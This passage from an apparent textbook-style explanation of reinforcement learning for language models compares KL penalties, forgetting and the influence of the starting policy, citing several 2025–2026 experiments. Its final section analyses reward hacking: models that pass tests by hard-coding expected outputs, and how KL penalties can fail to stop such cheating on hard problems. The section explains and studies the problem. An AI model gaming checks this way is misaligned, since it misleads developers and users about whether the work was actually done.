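Cheng and colleagues most often saw Pass@1 rise while Pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the original model rarely solved, Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Reinforcement learning can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves, particularly on tasks where the model was initially weak.

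### Changing the divergence

With a right-or-wrong reward, the exact optimum under either a forward or a reverse KL penalty keeps the reference policy's proportions among right answers. The forward KL is an obvious candidate for preserving variety, but at the optimum it only makes the policy wrong more often. In the example with 20% right at the start, the policy is right 92% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 99.98% under the reverse KL. Any advantage in variety from the forward KL must come from how training behaves before it reaches the optimum.

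Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested several divergences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained to write database queries. On problems that the original model solves in at least six of eight attempts, their method applies only the divergence, estimated from correct answers that the original model wrote. On harder problems, it applies only the reward. With the forward KL, the divergence term amounts to cloning the original model's correct answers.

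In the table, BIRD is a test from the same collection as the training problems, and Spider is a different set of database problems. The last column averages success in 8 to 64 attempts on six tests of mathematics, which was not in the training.

| Training | BIRD, 1 attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
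| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two, so it treats them symmetrically. Both this divergence and the forward KL preserved almost all of the model's mathematical ability. On the database tests, they reduced but did not eliminate the loss of variety.

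The reverse KL result is odd because the model did worse at mathematics with a penalty for moving away from the original model than with no penalty. Li and colleagues explain this by the reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on one kind of solution. Some of the gap on AIME 2024 is probably chance, since the test has only 30 questions, but it is harder to attribute to chance the drop on a larger set of olympiad problems, from 41.8% without a penalty to 33.8% with the reverse KL.

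The comparison also changes more than the direction of the KL, because in the forward version the model rehearses correct answers to problems it has already mastered. The choice of problems affects the results. When Li and colleagues used every training problem for both rehearsal and reinforcement learning with the Jensen–Shannon version, the share of BIRD problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose to 76.6%, above the original model's, but accuracy in one attempt fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO's.

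Zhang and Ba offer a cleaner comparison on the search task. With a moving reference and more precise estimates of the KL, the forward version scored 42.3% and the reverse version 36.4%. Adding a term that shifts some probability away from the likeliest tokens raised the reverse version to 42.5% but made little difference to the forward version. This suggests that the forward KL helped mainly by keeping the policy more random during training, and that other methods can do the same.

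### Forgetting without a penalty

Forgetting in a language model usually means getting worse at unrelated subjects, rather than losing skills needed later in the same task, as the Minecraft agent did. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found surprisingly little forgetting after reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, trying dozens of settings. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with much larger drops on the unrelated tests.

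Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution near the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards answers someone else wrote, however far they are from its own. They compared four training objectives to see whether learning from wrong answers could explain the difference instead. They attribute the difference to the source of the answers, because the methods that trained on the model's own answers preserved more.

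Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that could recognise digits and items of clothing. The network learned to label an even digit with any even number and an odd digit with any odd one, so many labellings were equally correct. The more it moved from its starting point on the digits, measured by KL divergence, the worse it became at recognising clothing. A single curve explained 96% of the variation, regardless of the training method. The researchers then worked out the perfectly accurate labelling with the smallest KL divergence from the original network and used it for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

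The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends the KL divergence on the new task as a practical way to estimate forgetting, and quotes the 96% figure, which comes from the digit experiment. The figure for the language models was 71%, which is still a strong relationship but makes the estimate less reliable.

Later results show that policies tend to stay close to the reference but do not always do so. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on database queries without a penalty cut the mathematics average from 60.4% to 52.4%. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement, because success in up to 64 attempts is sensitive to rare solutions that barely affect ordinary accuracy. A policy can also lose variety without moving far in reverse KL. In the example with two methods, always using the more likely one gives a divergence of 1.90 nats, compared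 with 1.61 for the filtered model.

Cheng and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the model as well as the task. Training on the same mathematics problems moved Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B in opposite directions on many other tests. Their theory is that a model applies the strategies favoured in training to similar-looking problems, and loses an ability it had if none of those strategies works on them. Supervised fine-tuning is riskier because it reinforces only the strategies the demonstrator used, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that earns the reward. Gemma was trained to imitate answers written by a larger Qwen model, and it got worse on every test outside mathematics.

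### What the starting model still decides

Without the penalty, the learner still depends on its starting policy. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on nine million puzzle games, then used GRPO on them without a KL penalty. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams. In a few games, the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, trying the hammer is often the better choice.

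When the hammer appeared in one in 23 such decisions in the original training games, most runs learned to switch at the right time. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, reinforcement learning cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

The expected number of groups of attempts with at least one hammer win predicted, before training, whether a run would learn to switch. Runs that could expect about 35 such groups had even odds of learning it. All 90 of the shorter runs failed to learn the switch, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four to eight times as much training. So the starting policy allowed the learner to use the hammer, but determined how much practice it needed to discover the hammer's value. A learner without a KL penalty has a better optimum in theory, but may never reach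 it.

### Passing the check without solving the problem

A checkable reward can also fail to measure what the designer wants. A program can pass its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, and bad reasoning can produce a correct final number. At the optimum, a KL penalty preserves the reference policy's relative probabilities among all passing answers, honest or not. If the reference policy solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and cheats successfully 0.1% of the time, cheating accounts for only about 0.5% of the passing answers at any β.

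On a very hard problem, the same rule leads to cheating. If the reference policy succeeds honestly once in 100,000 attempts and cheats 0.1% of the time, 99% of passing answers are cheats. At β = 0.1, the optimum passes the check 96% of the time, nearly always by cheating. A β of 0.2 would be a better compromise, with a pass rate of 13% on the hard problem and 97% on the easier one. But DeepSeek and NVIDIA used coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001, which are hundreds of times smaller, and at those values the penalty would do almost nothing to prevent cheating.

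These figures treat each problem separately, but a network can carry a habit from one problem to another. In the puzzle experiment, runs that learned to switch tools usually did so for all nine rules tested, and one run switched for a rule on which it had never tried the alternative during training. If cheating spreads the same way, a model that learns to cheat on impossible problems may also cheat on problems it could solve.

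NVIDIA's researchers ran into a milder problem that their small KL penalty did not prevent. Partway through training, the model began to repeat its answers and fail to stop. They corrected this with reward shaping, subtracting reward from answers that did not end properly.
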